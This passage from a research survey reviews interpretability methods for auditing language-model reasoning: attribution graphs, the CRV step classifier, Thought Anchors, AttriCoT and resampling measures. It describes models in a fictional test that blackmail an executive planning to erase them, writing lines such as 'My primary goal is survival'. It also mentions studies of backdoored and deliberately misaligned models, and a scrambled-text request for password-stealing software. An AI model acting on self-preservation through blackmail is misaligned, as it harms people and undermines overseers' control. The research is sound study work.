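Frozen attention is one common cause of failure. The graph shows what information a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the reason, which is that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model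 recognised 1945 as correct.

This gap matters for revisions. By step 5 of the baker's trace, the text contains both the wrong product, 46, and the corrected one, 48. The graph for the next token might show that the model copied 48, but the auditor would also want to know why it didn't copy 46, which probably depends on attention.

Several later projects study attention directly. An attention head computes where to attend by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these matches in terms of pairs of features and adds the explanations to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for simple, interpretable components in the joint space of queries and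 keys. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining individual heads. These methods are not yet standard, and graphs made with *CLT-Forge* still freeze attention.

Error nodes cause a different kind of failure because they feed into other nodes but have no incoming arrows or labels, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training.

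The graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that well-known names suppress. An auditor trying to explain why the model invents facts about somebody may need to know why these features were inactive, but by default the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional "Michael Batkin". An auditor who doesn't already suspect such a mechanism might not think of the right comparison.

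Labels can also mislead. Anthropic's researchers looked for a general "say during" feature using twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so labelling any of them "say during" would be too broad. The researchers also mislabelled several features when they studied the model's arithmetic, where labels are among the easiest to check.

The replacement model's mechanisms can also differ from the original's. The researchers switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered the effects perfectly. In another test, they made the same change to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.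 Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

### Planned words

An attribution graph can reveal an influence that spans several words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph for that word led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the final word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

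*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that suit it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is" should first write "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave such prompts to models from the open Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when that was correct.

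The graphs for these prompts contained features for the planned word. Switching them off made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five often corrected the model where it had been wrong. Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the changes with all the other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect on the output, and the effects were much weaker. The feature for "accountant" therefore seems to work partly through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

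Results on poetry were less clear. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme early in the line, but they seldom adapted the rest of the line to it. The "rabbit" example shows that a model can plan a line around its ending, but an auditor can't assume that every model does.

### Single neurons as nodes

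Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and they introduce the error nodes. Using the model's own neurons as nodes would avoid both problems, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the block's output. In 2025 the Anthropic researchers tried neuron graphs, keeping only strongly active neurons, and found that transcoder features did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and completeness.

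Several studies from late 2026 have reopened the question. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how broadly one defines a job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

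Graphs also need to be small enough to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons at each token, and the model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000.

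That is far more nodes than the 235 features active per token in Anthropic's transcoder. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the transcoder has a sizeable error. Explaining one output token should also take fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. inneratom-ai says earlier work at the research organisation Transluce showed that circuits of neurons can be both small and faithful. Neurons may therefore be easier to label than researchers had assumed, but their graphs may still be too large to read without heavy pruning.

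### Tests with auditors

None of these studies compares auditors who have attribution graphs with auditors who don't. Their interventions test whether a graph describes the model correctly, not whether someone who reads the graph finds more errors, finds them faster or raises fewer false alarms. Other researchers have trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from such graphs, but that doesn't show what a human reader would gain either.

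Researchers have also run auditing tests with other tools that look inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They gave these descriptions to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better than those using baseline methods and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The descriptions are plain text without a graph's arrows, so the result is evidence that looking inside a model helps with auditing, but little evidence that graphs do.

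Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as backdoors. They compared each neuron before and after that training and could identify neurons behind the new behaviour. Those neurons helped an auditor discover what the behaviour was. This method looks for changes across a whole model, whereas an attribution graph explains one token.

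Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned towards work with nearer-term uses, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so auditors who read only the trace may miss more of it.

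## Detecting wrong steps from attribution graphs

A long trace would need more attribution graphs than a person could read, but a program can compare thousands of them and learn how the graphs of wrong steps differ from those of correct ones. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026; first released October 2025) introduces a method for doing this, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). CRV builds one graph for each step of a trace and reduces it to a fixed list of numbers, the step's "structural fingerprint". A classifier then predicts from these numbers whether the step is correct.

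### From a graph to a list of numbers

The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each of its 32 layers, whereas Anthropic's features could write to several layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps at most the 128 most active at each token. The researchers computed the graphs with *circuit-tracer* and pruned them to the parts that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. Their measurements fall into three groups:

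- **Global statistics:** the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain.
- **Node statistics:** the mean, maximum and spread of the features' activations, the influence of error nodes, and the number of active features in each layer.
- **Topological measurements:** the number and strength of the arrows, the density of the graph, the importance of its hubs, the number of disconnected pieces, and the lengths of its paths.

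The Dallas graph illustrates three of the topological measurements. Suppose it has six nodes ("Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital", "say Austin" and the output "Austin") and six arrows, including a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Density is the number of arrows divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes, which is 6/(6 × 5), or 0.20. The shortest path from "Dallas" to the output has two arrows, but would have three without the shortcut. Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Paths connect six pairs of nodes other than "say Austin", and four of those paths run through "say Austin", which makes it the hub of the graph.

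None of these numbers depends on what the features represent. If the model had activated features for California instead of Texas, it could have output the wrong capital and the graph could still have had the same fingerprint.

### Datasets and labels

Zhao and colleagues had the model solve three kinds of problem: true-or-false expressions built with "and", "or" and "not", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and school word problems from the public dataset GSM8K. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged each step. For the first two tasks, they also had the smaller model write what remained of the expression after each step, and a program checked whether its value had changed. They kept only the steps on which the judge and the program agreed.

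Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 of these steps by hand. Their consensus matched the judge on 84.1% of steps, and they matched each other on 87.3%. Those figures are high partly because most steps are correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.26 between the humans and the judge and 0.42 among the humans.

Most disagreements concerned steps that came after an earlier error, so the researchers cut every trace after its first wrong step. This makes the labels cleaner but removes any later correction. They would keep steps 1 and 2 of the baker's trace and discard the rest, including the revision in step 4.

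### Detection scores

The main score is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a random wrong step a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The baselines included measures of the model's uncertainty about the next token, measures of how its hidden states change across layers, and probes (small classifiers trained on the hidden states). The last two rows of the table give the share of correct steps that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

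| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Wrong steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best baseline | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| Correct steps flagged, best baseline | 88.4% | 63.3% | 86.3% |
| Correct steps flagged, CRV | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |

CRV beat every baseline on all three tasks, but wrong steps are so rare that an auditor would still face many false alarms. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. A threshold that caught 114 of them would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would contain an error. On GSM8K, about 8% of the flagged steps would contain an error, barely more than the 6.6% among steps picked at random.

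The topological measurements contributed least. Removing them lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3%. This suggests that CRV relies more on how active and influential the features are than on how the arrows connect them, although the groups overlap, so the result doesn't show how well each would do alone.

### Simpler explanations for the scores

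Zhao and colleagues did not compare CRV with a classifier that uses only text length or step position. This comparison matters because the number of active features is one of the measurements that differ most clearly between correct and wrong steps on GSM8K. The transcoders keep a roughly fixed number of features per token, so this count may largely reflect how much text the model has processed. Cutting traces after the first error also makes each wrong step the last one in its trace.

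Simple features of a model's text can predict whether its answer is right almost as well as a probe of its hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. A hidden-state probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 81%. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 77% to 78%.

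They also tried to locate the step after which sampled continuations almost never reached the right answer. No single probe did this better than a rule that predicts a late step from the length of the trace. These probes use hidden states, not attribution graphs, so the result doesn't refute CRV, but a graph-based localization method should have to beat the same rule.

CRV's baselines also lacked a text-based verifier. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reused the CRV labels for arithmetic and GSM8K to test several ways of scoring steps. Scores based on a process reward model, which is trained to grade reasoning steps from their text, performed best. Length, position and formatting were also useful, so a classifier could exploit these regularities in the data without detecting any reasoning error. The paper did not test CRV's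 graphs, which leaves open whether CRV would beat a good text-based verifier.

They also show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good localization. In a trace of three steps where only the third is wrong, one method might give the steps risk scores of 0.7, 0.0 and 0.8, and another 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both rank the wrong step highest, so both have a perfect AUROC. But an auditor who stops at the first score above 0.5 would stop at a correct step with the first method and at the error with the second.

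### Other tasks and other models

A classifier trained on one task mostly failed on the others. This table shows the share of correct steps the classifier flags when it catches 95% of the wrong ones. Random guessing would flag about 95% of correct steps.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 79.2% | 72.9% | 95.7% |
| Arithmetic | 87.6% | 37.1% | 94.4% |
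| GSM8K | 97.3% | 91.9% | 79.6% |

When transferred between GSM8K and the two synthetic tasks, the classifiers did little or no better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. The same result could also occur if the classifiers had partly learned quirks of each dataset. Either way, an auditor would need labelled errors from a task before using CRV on it.

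The closest follow-up is *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares a lead author with CRV, so it is not an independent replication. It builds a graph for each line of code that a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B-it, writes in Python, Java or C++. *CodeCircuit* reports that these graphs predict correctness better than measures based on the model's output or hidden states. GPT-4o labelled each line, so the classifier learned to predict GPT-4o's judgments rather than the result of running the code.

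Other groups have found structural differences between the graphs of right and wrong answers. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares 500 correct with 500 wrong answers in each dataset, all from models that answer from retrieved documents. The graphs of correct answers were deeper and denser, while those of wrong answers were shallow and dominated by a few nodes. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports average differences between the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. Both studies compare whole answers, and a difference between averages can be too small to identify an individual error. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) builds its graphs from attention instead and uses a measure of their curvature as input to a classifier that checks steps.

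### Two repaired steps

Zhao and colleagues show two cases in which they repaired a wrong step by changing one feature. In the first, the model had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding them. CRV flagged this step, and the measurements that most influenced the classifier pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer. The researchers found a feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the error and set that feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

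The second repair was for the expression (−(5 + (4 × 9))). The model had correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before this step, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These cases show that the chosen features can change what the model writes. Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they report neither a success rate over a larger set of errors nor a comparison with randomly chosen features. The first feature is also in the last layer, right before the output, so suppressing it may do little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. In that case, the repair would show what pushed the model towards the wrong operation at that point, but not why the model ignored the inner parentheses. A study by He and colleagues also reports correcting faulty code by changing nodes in its graph.

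### Prediction and explanation

The CRV classifier outputs only a probability of error, although Zhao and colleagues present the method as a way to learn why a computation fails. An auditor who learns that a step has a dense graph or a high maximum activation still doesn't know what is wrong with it. In the repaired examples, people found the explanation by looking up individual features and working out what they represented. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier uses summary statistics and ignores what features mean. It could not, for example, check whether an addition feature is active where the problem calls for addition.

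The graphs may also describe the computation that follows a mistake instead of the one that produced it. CRV builds each graph at the last token of a finished step, and an attribution graph explains the prediction of the next token. For the baker's "4 × 12 = 46.", the graph would therefore explain what the model writes after the full stop, although it might still contain traces of the faulty multiplication.

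The researchers also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model wrote the step being tested. The AUROC on arithmetic fell from 92.5% to 86.0%, but on GSM8K it stayed at about 70%. The classifier can therefore partly predict an error the model hasn't made yet. It may be partly detecting how hard the problem is at that point, which would help an auditor decide where to look but would not explain the mistake.

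Zhao and colleagues did not test CRV with auditors either. The results support the claim that attribution graphs contain information about whether a step is wrong, but the only evidence that the graphs help a person understand the error is two worked examples, which the researchers who built the method interpreted themselves.

### Cost and access

Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument that requires too much computation for routine checking. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 high-end graphics cards, and generating the graphs takes more computation for every step. Hanna and Ameisen needed between a few seconds and two minutes per graph for models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At one or two minutes each, graphs for every sentence of a 144-sentence trace would take between two and five hours. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided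 Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer graphs because it traces only selected tokens.

The measurements depend on the transcoders, because a different set of features would produce a different graph. Reassuringly, further training on chat data changed the AUROC by less than two percentage points on every task. But an auditor who switches to another model needs new transcoders and new labelled steps from that model. CRV also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a website or API.

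The published CRV results cover only one model. The researchers chose it partly because it doesn't search and backtrack as reasoning models do, and they expected searching and backtracking to obscure the computation behind a single step. The method is therefore untested on the long, self-correcting traces that are hardest to audit by reading.

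## Thought Anchors and the effect of one sentence on later ones

Bogdan and colleagues study long, self-correcting traces. They treat each sentence as a node and run experiments to find which later sentences and final answers depend on it, so their arrows are influence links. They call a sentence with unusually strong influence a "thought anchor".

"Thought Anchors" mainly studied DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of the ten, for a total of 20 traces. GPT-4o then sorted the sentences in these traces into eight types. The most common were active computation (33%), fact retrieval (20%), plan generation (16%)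 and uncertainty management (14%), which includes backtracking sentences that begin with "Wait".

### Replacing a sentence and continuing

A simple way to test a sentence's effect is to stop the model just before and just after it, make the model answer each time, and compare the answers. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, sentences that performed active computation had the largest effect. But forced answers don't capture the effect of a sentence that leads the model to a calculation it hasn't done yet. Researchers still use them. For example, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) applies them to two much larger models to see which of four options each model favours partway through a trace.

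Their main measure therefore lets the model continue. To test a sentence Sᵢ, they generate 100 rollouts from the point just before it, where the model writes some sentence Tᵢ in its place, and 100 from the point just after it. They compare the two sets of final answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

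The sum runs over all the answers a, and the result is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when step 4 is present, the baker's trace leads to 30 in 90% of rollouts and to 28 in 10%. When the model writes something else in place of step 4, the shares are 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03.

Often the replacement Tᵢ means the same as the original, and such a rollout reveals little about what Sᵢ contributes. The researchers therefore use a second model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, and keep only the replacements whose similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in their data. This gives the counterfactual importance of a sentence:

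importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

A is the final answer with Sᵢ in place, A′ is the answer after replacing it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". This is a total effect, because everything after the sentence can change.

By this measure, planning and uncertainty management matter more than fact retrieval and active computation. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same problems. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that high-level sentences steer the trace, while many calculations follow from a plan the model has already made.

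The same rollouts also provide arrows between sentences. For a later sentence F, the strength of the arrow is

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | Sᵢ replaced)

where a sentence with a similar enough meaning counts as an appearance of F. This is a total effect too, and it can be negative.

In one trace, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It calculated a difference of 89 and then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of a later step-by-step check by 0.32. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of another check by 0.22. That earlier sentence counts 48 page numbers ending in 4, but there are 49. The arrows show which sentences made checking more or less likely, but they don't mark the wrong count.

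### Receiver heads

Attention offers a cheaper signal, because the model computes it anyway. For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights between every pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from the later ones, ignoring its nearest neighbours. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. To find the second kind, the researchers calculated the kurtosis of each head's scores:

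kurtosis = mean of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴

Here x is a sentence's score, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If one sentence in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 8.1. If half of them score 1, it is 1. The heads with the highest kurtosis are called receiver heads. They attend most to sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and little to those that perform active computation.

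Attention alone doesn't show that a sentence had an effect, so the researchers also disabled heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems. The intact model was right 64% of the time. Disabling 512 of its 1,920 heads reduced this to 28% when they chose the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they chose mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the difference was small (49% and 53%). Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the difference was clear only with more than a quarter of all heads disabled.

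A sentence's position also affects its score. A later sentence has more sentences before it competing for attention, which lowers its score, but it is closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues corrected for this only by ignoring nearby sentences.

### Hiding a sentence from attention

To estimate direct effects instead, the researchers leave the whole trace as written and prevent every later token from attending to one sentence. Let Kₜ be the KL divergence between the model's predictions for token t with and without this change. The effect on a later sentence with n tokens is

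effect(Sᵢ → Sⱼ) = (1/n) × Σ log Kₜ

Keeping the text fixed prevents the masked sentence from affecting later ones by changing the wording in between, but it doesn't isolate a purely direct effect. The model also can't attend to the masked sentence when it processes the sentences in between. This changes their hidden states, which the model uses to process later sentences.

| Measure | What the researchers do | What it captures |
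|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Stop the trace and demand an answer | Effect on an immediate answer |
| Counterfactual importance | Replace a sentence and let the model continue | Total effect on the final answer |
| Sentence-to-sentence importance | Replace a sentence and let the model continue | Total effect on a later sentence |
| Receiver-head score | Record attention | Attention received, not an effect |
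| Attention suppression | Hide a sentence and keep the later text | Roughly the direct effect on a later sentence |

Attention suppression and resampling agree only weakly about which sentences are connected. Their scores correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its average effect on later sentences in the resampling experiment was also weak, at 0.22.

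Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, given that the measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. But an auditor who graphed the same trace with two of these measures could still get quite different arrows. *ReasoningFlow* found that the suppression scores predicted human-readable links no better than picking the nearest steps did.

### How many bits 66666 needs

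Bogdan and colleagues illustrate their measures with the question of how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The model starts towards 20, which is five hexadecimal digits times four bits each, but ends at the correct answer, 19. The first 6 is 0110 in binary, and a number's leading zero doesn't count.

| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2–11 | Each digit is four bits, so five digits make 20 bits |
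| 12 | It should check this, perhaps for a leading zero |
| 13 | It could calculate the decimal value instead |
| 14–33 | The decimal value is 419,430 |
| 34–41 | This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so it needs 19 bits |
| 42–45 | This conflicts with the earlier 20 |
| 46–63 | A second calculation also gives 19 |
| 64–66 | Perhaps the difference arises because leading zeros don't count |

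Sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value", has the highest counterfactual importance of any sentence in the response. In the rollouts, accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this change because the model has only proposed the new calculation at that point.

The researchers list five sentences that the model wrote at this position in other rollouts. Two of them proposed converting the number to decimal or converting it step by step, and both led to the right answer. The other three led to a wrong answer, even though one of them noted that the first digit is 0110 in binary, which explains the mistake.

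The error is the plan in sentence 3 to multiply the number of digits by four, which the model carries out in sentence 8. Sentence 13, the most important sentence, leads the model away from that error, so an auditor looking for the error should not simply pick the most important sentence. The drop in accuracy before sentence 13 is a better clue, though it identifies a stretch of text rather than a single step.

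Attention suppression adds arrows for the later correction. The strongest arrows run from the doubt in sentence 12 to the new result in sentence 43 and the explanation in sentence 66, and from sentence 43 to the question in sentence 65 about why the results differ. Other arrows link the decimal value in sentence 32 to the decision in sentence 46 to check it and to its confirmation in sentence 59. The revision appears in the graph as a chain of new nodes, but the arrows don't show which sentences agree and which conflict.

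Bogdan and colleagues also built a web tool that draws a trace as a DAG, with larger nodes for more important sentences, and lets users compare alternative rollouts. They suggest that it could help with debugging, but they did not test it with users.

### AttriCoT

AttriCoT, the deletion method from Wei and colleagues at IBM, generates no new text. The units it deletes are usually paragraphs and can come from the question or the response.

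The method uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. AttriCoT has one equation for each unit t of the response:

L(t) = c(t) + Σ b(j, t) × present(j) + u(t)

L(t) is the average log probability of the tokens in unit t. The sum covers all earlier units j, including those in the question. The value of present(j) is 1 if unit j is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The constant c(t) is the baseline, and u(t) covers everything the other terms leave out. The coefficient b(j, t) is the strength of the arrow from j to t.

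Suppose step 5 of the baker's trace has an average log probability of −0.2 when the text is complete, −0.5 without step 3 and −2.4 without step 4. The arrow from step 3 then has a strength of 0.3, and the arrow from step 4 has a strength of 2.2. By default, the method removes only one unit at a time, so each coefficient is the drop in log probability. The linear model adds information beyond these drops only when the experimenter also removes several units together.

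To compare methods, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those each method ranked highest, and recorded how far the log probability of the later unit fell. A larger area under the curve of this drop against the share of units removed means the method found more influential units. They tested four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The main competitor was their adaptation of the attention-suppression method, which also measures KL divergence but can remove a sentence from the text instead of hiding it. The original paper takes the logarithm of the divergence, but its code does not, and the version without the logarithm performed better. The table compares AttriCoT with that version.

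| Dataset | AttriCoT's gain across the four models |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3% to 19% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 10% to 17% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 9% to 16% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 12% to 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −0.2% to 4% |

AttriCoT did best in all but one case, but the test favours it because both the method and the test remove units and measure the log probability of the words the model actually wrote. KL divergence, by contrast, also counts changes in the probabilities of other words. The result supports using AttriCoT to predict the effect of deleting parts of a trace, but it doesn't show that AttriCoT's arrows help auditors find more errors.

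The scores also show that a unit's influence falls steeply over the next few units and then levels off into a long tail. Parts of the question have the most influence at the start of the trace, less as the model builds its own reasoning, and often more again in the second half. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model is then checking an answer against the question, but they have not confirmed this.

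### Sentences that repeat an idea

Removing one sentence can have little effect if another contains the same information. Suppose the baker's trace continued after step 4 with "So there are 48 rolls." Removing either sentence would leave 48 in the text, so the log probability of step 5 might fall by only 0.1. Removing both might lower it by 2.4. AttriCoT would draw two weak arrows and predict a drop of 0.2 for the pair.

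A larger version of AttriCoT also removes randomly chosen pairs, but this improved its scores by at most about 1%. With 150 units there are more than 11,000 pairs, so it would rarely remove a particular redundant pair. A linear equation also has no term for a loss that occurs only when both units are missing.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* handles redundancy by testing each step twice. It changes the step's numbers once with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and once after changing the earlier numbers as well, which tests whether the step is sufficient by itself. If E₁ and E₂ are the resulting changes in the model's confidence in its original answer, the score is

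TTS = ½ × (|E₁| + |E₂|)

The repeated "48 rolls" would have a small E₁, because step 4 still gives the right number, but possibly a large E₂. Even so, the scores were 0.005 or lower for more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH problems, and for nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B. Another model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was removed. Like other forced-answer tests, this one can miss a plan whose effect comes later, and its method of altering numbers doesn't work on sentences without any.

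Resampling has a related problem, because a model may return to an idea soon after an experimenter removes it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this persistence as resilience. They replace a sentence and search the continuation for the sentence closest in meaning. If it is similar enough, they resample again from there, and they count the rounds until the idea stays away. They then recalculate importance using only rollouts in which it never returns:

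importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

The new measure was applied to four reasoning models in a fictional test. The model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. It sometimes blackmails him. With ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence seemed to matter about equally. With the new measure, planning sentences stood out, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. The models also dropped these statements after one to four rounds.

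The new measure has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what the model writes later. A rollout that never again mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever caused the model to drop the plan. The measure may therefore overstate the importance of planning sentences. The low scores for survival statements are harder to explain this way, and inserting such statements into traces also had almost no effect.

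### Text the model would not have written

Deleting step 2 of the baker example makes the text go straight from the question to "46 − 18 = 28", with no source for 46. The model would be unlikely to write this itself, so its response may reflect the odd text as well as the missing step. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with attention suppression, which creates a situation the model never encountered in training.

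Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in other contexts had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail or exposed the executive. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. In the blackmail test, the model continued as if nothing had changed after 25% of the handwritten insertions and 11% of its own sentences.

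The pattern differed in mathematics, where the model ignored 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. An unnatural edit may therefore distort the result less in a calculation than in a decision, although these figures cover only the text immediately after the insertion.

### Helpful and harmful steps

KL divergence is never negative, so a high score doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards the right answer or away from it. The score can also be high when only the wrong answers change. Suppose half of the rollouts for the baker problem give the right answer, 30, with or without a certain sentence, but the sentence lowers the share that answer 28 from 40% to 10% and raises the share that answer 10 from 10% to 40%. The divergence is about 0.42.

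Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a signed measure called advantage instead:

advantage = P(chosen answer | step kept) − P(chosen answer | trace up to the step)

The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the model eventually gave. The researchers estimate each probability from 50 rollouts and look for lasting changes of more than 10 percentage points. In a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode turned off, only about 2% of steps caused such a change.

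These steps can be hard to recognise from the text. In a geometry problem, the model twice checked for a possible error. The first check had no effect, but the second found a wrong sign and raised the probability of the model's eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

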